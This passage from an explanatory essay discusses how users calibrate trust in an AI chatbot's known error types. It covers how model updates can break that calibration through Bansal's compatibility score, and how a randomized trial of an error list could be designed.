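The company could also offer a short exercise with real errors from the audit, since practice with missing alarms helped more than a warning in the spacecraft simulation. A new user might judge ten answers, including four time-zone errors and three near misses, and see the correct answer after each. The company should also tell her that errors are much rarer in normal use, since seeing nearly half the answers wrong could put her off the chatbot altogether. The exercise should include a few unlisted errors too, because practice may help only with the kinds of failure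 it covers.

### When the model changes

A list describes one version of a model, and an update to the model can make the list wrong. Bansal gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so she now follows it in the cases where it fails.

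Bansal tested this with the assembly-line game. Workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the new errors were a subset of the old ones (for example, only small blue squares instead of all blue squares), and the workers' scores improved. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and the workers' scores fell below what Bansal estimates they would have earned with no update. Bansal extrapolated that estimate from the results of earlier workers who had no update, so it is weaker evidence than a separate group would have provided.

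To measure the problem, Bansal defines a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

*compatibility* = *answers right in both versions* / *answers right in the old version*

An updated model can get many cases wrong that the old version got right. Bansal trained simple prediction models on 200 examples, then trained new versions on 5,000. One new version predicted deaths in hospital more accurately overall, but it was right on only 40% of the cases the old version had got right. Few developers would start from so little data, and these models are far simpler than a chatbot, so the example shows only that such a large loss is possible.

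Suppose version 2 of the travel chatbot makes only 60 errors on the same 1,000 questions. It now gets only 5 of 50 questions about time zones wrong, but it gets 25 of 60 questions about luggage sizes wrong, all 25 of which version 1 answered correctly. Version 1 also made the other 30 errors. Version 2's compatibility score is high, at 875 out of 900, or 97%, despite the new luggage errors.

The travel agent still has the old list. She checks all 50 time-zone answers, spreads 250 checks over the rest, and catches about 19 errors, hardly more than the 18 she would catch by checking at random. If she has also learned from experience to trust the chatbot on luggage and never checks those answers, she catches only about 13. With an up-to-date entry on luggage, she would catch about 34.

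The company should put a version number and test date on every list and publish a change note with each update. The note should withdraw entries that no longer apply and name anything that used to work and now fails. Readers are unlikely to discover these new failures themselves, because they have stopped checking the tasks that used to work. The company can find both kinds of change by giving each version the same audit questions, as long as it keeps the questions private so that nobody trains the chatbot on them.

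Bansal is sceptical about relying on such notes. Developers may update a system too often for users to keep relearning it, and some changes, such as in how a self-driving car processes sensor data, may be impossible to describe in terms people understand. The alternative is to train the new model with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old one got right. In Bansal's tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one could make the new model noticeably worse. Cabrera and colleagues are more hopeful that new descriptions could prepare users for an update, but they didn't test this either. Changes in a chatbot's answers about luggage are at least easier to describe than changes in how a car processes sensor data.

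Marai and colleagues point out that a model trained on past data also becomes less accurate as the world changes. As soon as an airline introduces new luggage rules, for example, its chatbot's old answers become wrong, so the company should repeat the audit regularly even if it hasn't changed the model.

### A trial of the list

To test whether the list works, the company could recruit people who plan trips and randomly assign them to see no list, a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, or the specific list. The general warning is needed for comparison because a list might help merely by making people more careful. If people with the list catch more time-zone errors than people with the warning, the details must have helped.

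Each person would answer 48 travel questions, see the chatbot's answer to each, and then answer again. They could look up 14 of the answers, about 30%. The questions would be of three types:

| Type of question | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Listed: times in two time zones | 6: do people catch the errors on the list? | 6: do they reject good answers as well? |
| Similar: times in one place | 3: does the stated strength make them careless? | 9: do they apply the warning too widely? |
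| Unlisted: other subjects | 6: do they take silence as a sign of safety? | 18: do they start to doubt everything? |

The researchers should score each of these six cells separately, because one overall score could hide the fact that a list helps with time zones and does harm everywhere else. They should also record which answers people look up and whether they find the error, so they can tell at which step the list fails, if it does. After the main task, they could ask people what was on the list and which of several new questions it applied to. Asking earlier would remind people to use the list.

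About 31% of the answers in this trial are wrong, compared with 10% in normal use, because at the normal rate each person would need to see around 80 answers outside A to encounter six unlisted errors. People who notice so many mistakes may become unusually cautious, so the researchers shouldn't tell them their scores until the end. The researchers should also weight the results to match the audit, where 30 errors in 100 were on the list.

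This weighting greatly affects the list's estimated benefit. Suppose people follow 50% of wrong time-zone answers after the general warning and 35% after the list. With 30 such errors, the list prevents 4.5 mistakes. But if the list also makes people follow 65% of unlisted errors instead of 60%, it causes 3.5 mistakes across 70 unlisted errors, leaving a net reduction of only one mistake.

A small trial could detect the benefit but miss the harm. If people vary moderately in how cautious they are, researchers would need about 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point improvement on listed errors. For the same chance of detecting the 5-point increase on unlisted errors, they would need about 600 in each group. Cabrera and colleagues had 25. The researchers should also choose one main measure in advance, because with so many cells to compare, one is likely to look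 impressive by chance. The measure could be the number of wrong answers people follow per 1,000, weighted to match the audit.

All participants should return about a month later to answer new questions of the same types. The studies by Cabrera and colleagues and by Stringham and colleagues tested people only while they could see the descriptions or soon after a lesson, so they didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. Half of the people who saw the list could get a reminder before the second session, to test whether forgetting explains any loss of benefit. If a quarter of participants don't return, the researchers would need to start with about 800 in each group.

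The company could test change notes in another session. Everyone would switch to version 2, and a random half of those with the list would receive a note that the new version is better at time zones and worse at luggage sizes. This would show whether a sentence or two can spare people from discovering such changes by losing money, as Bansal's workers had to.
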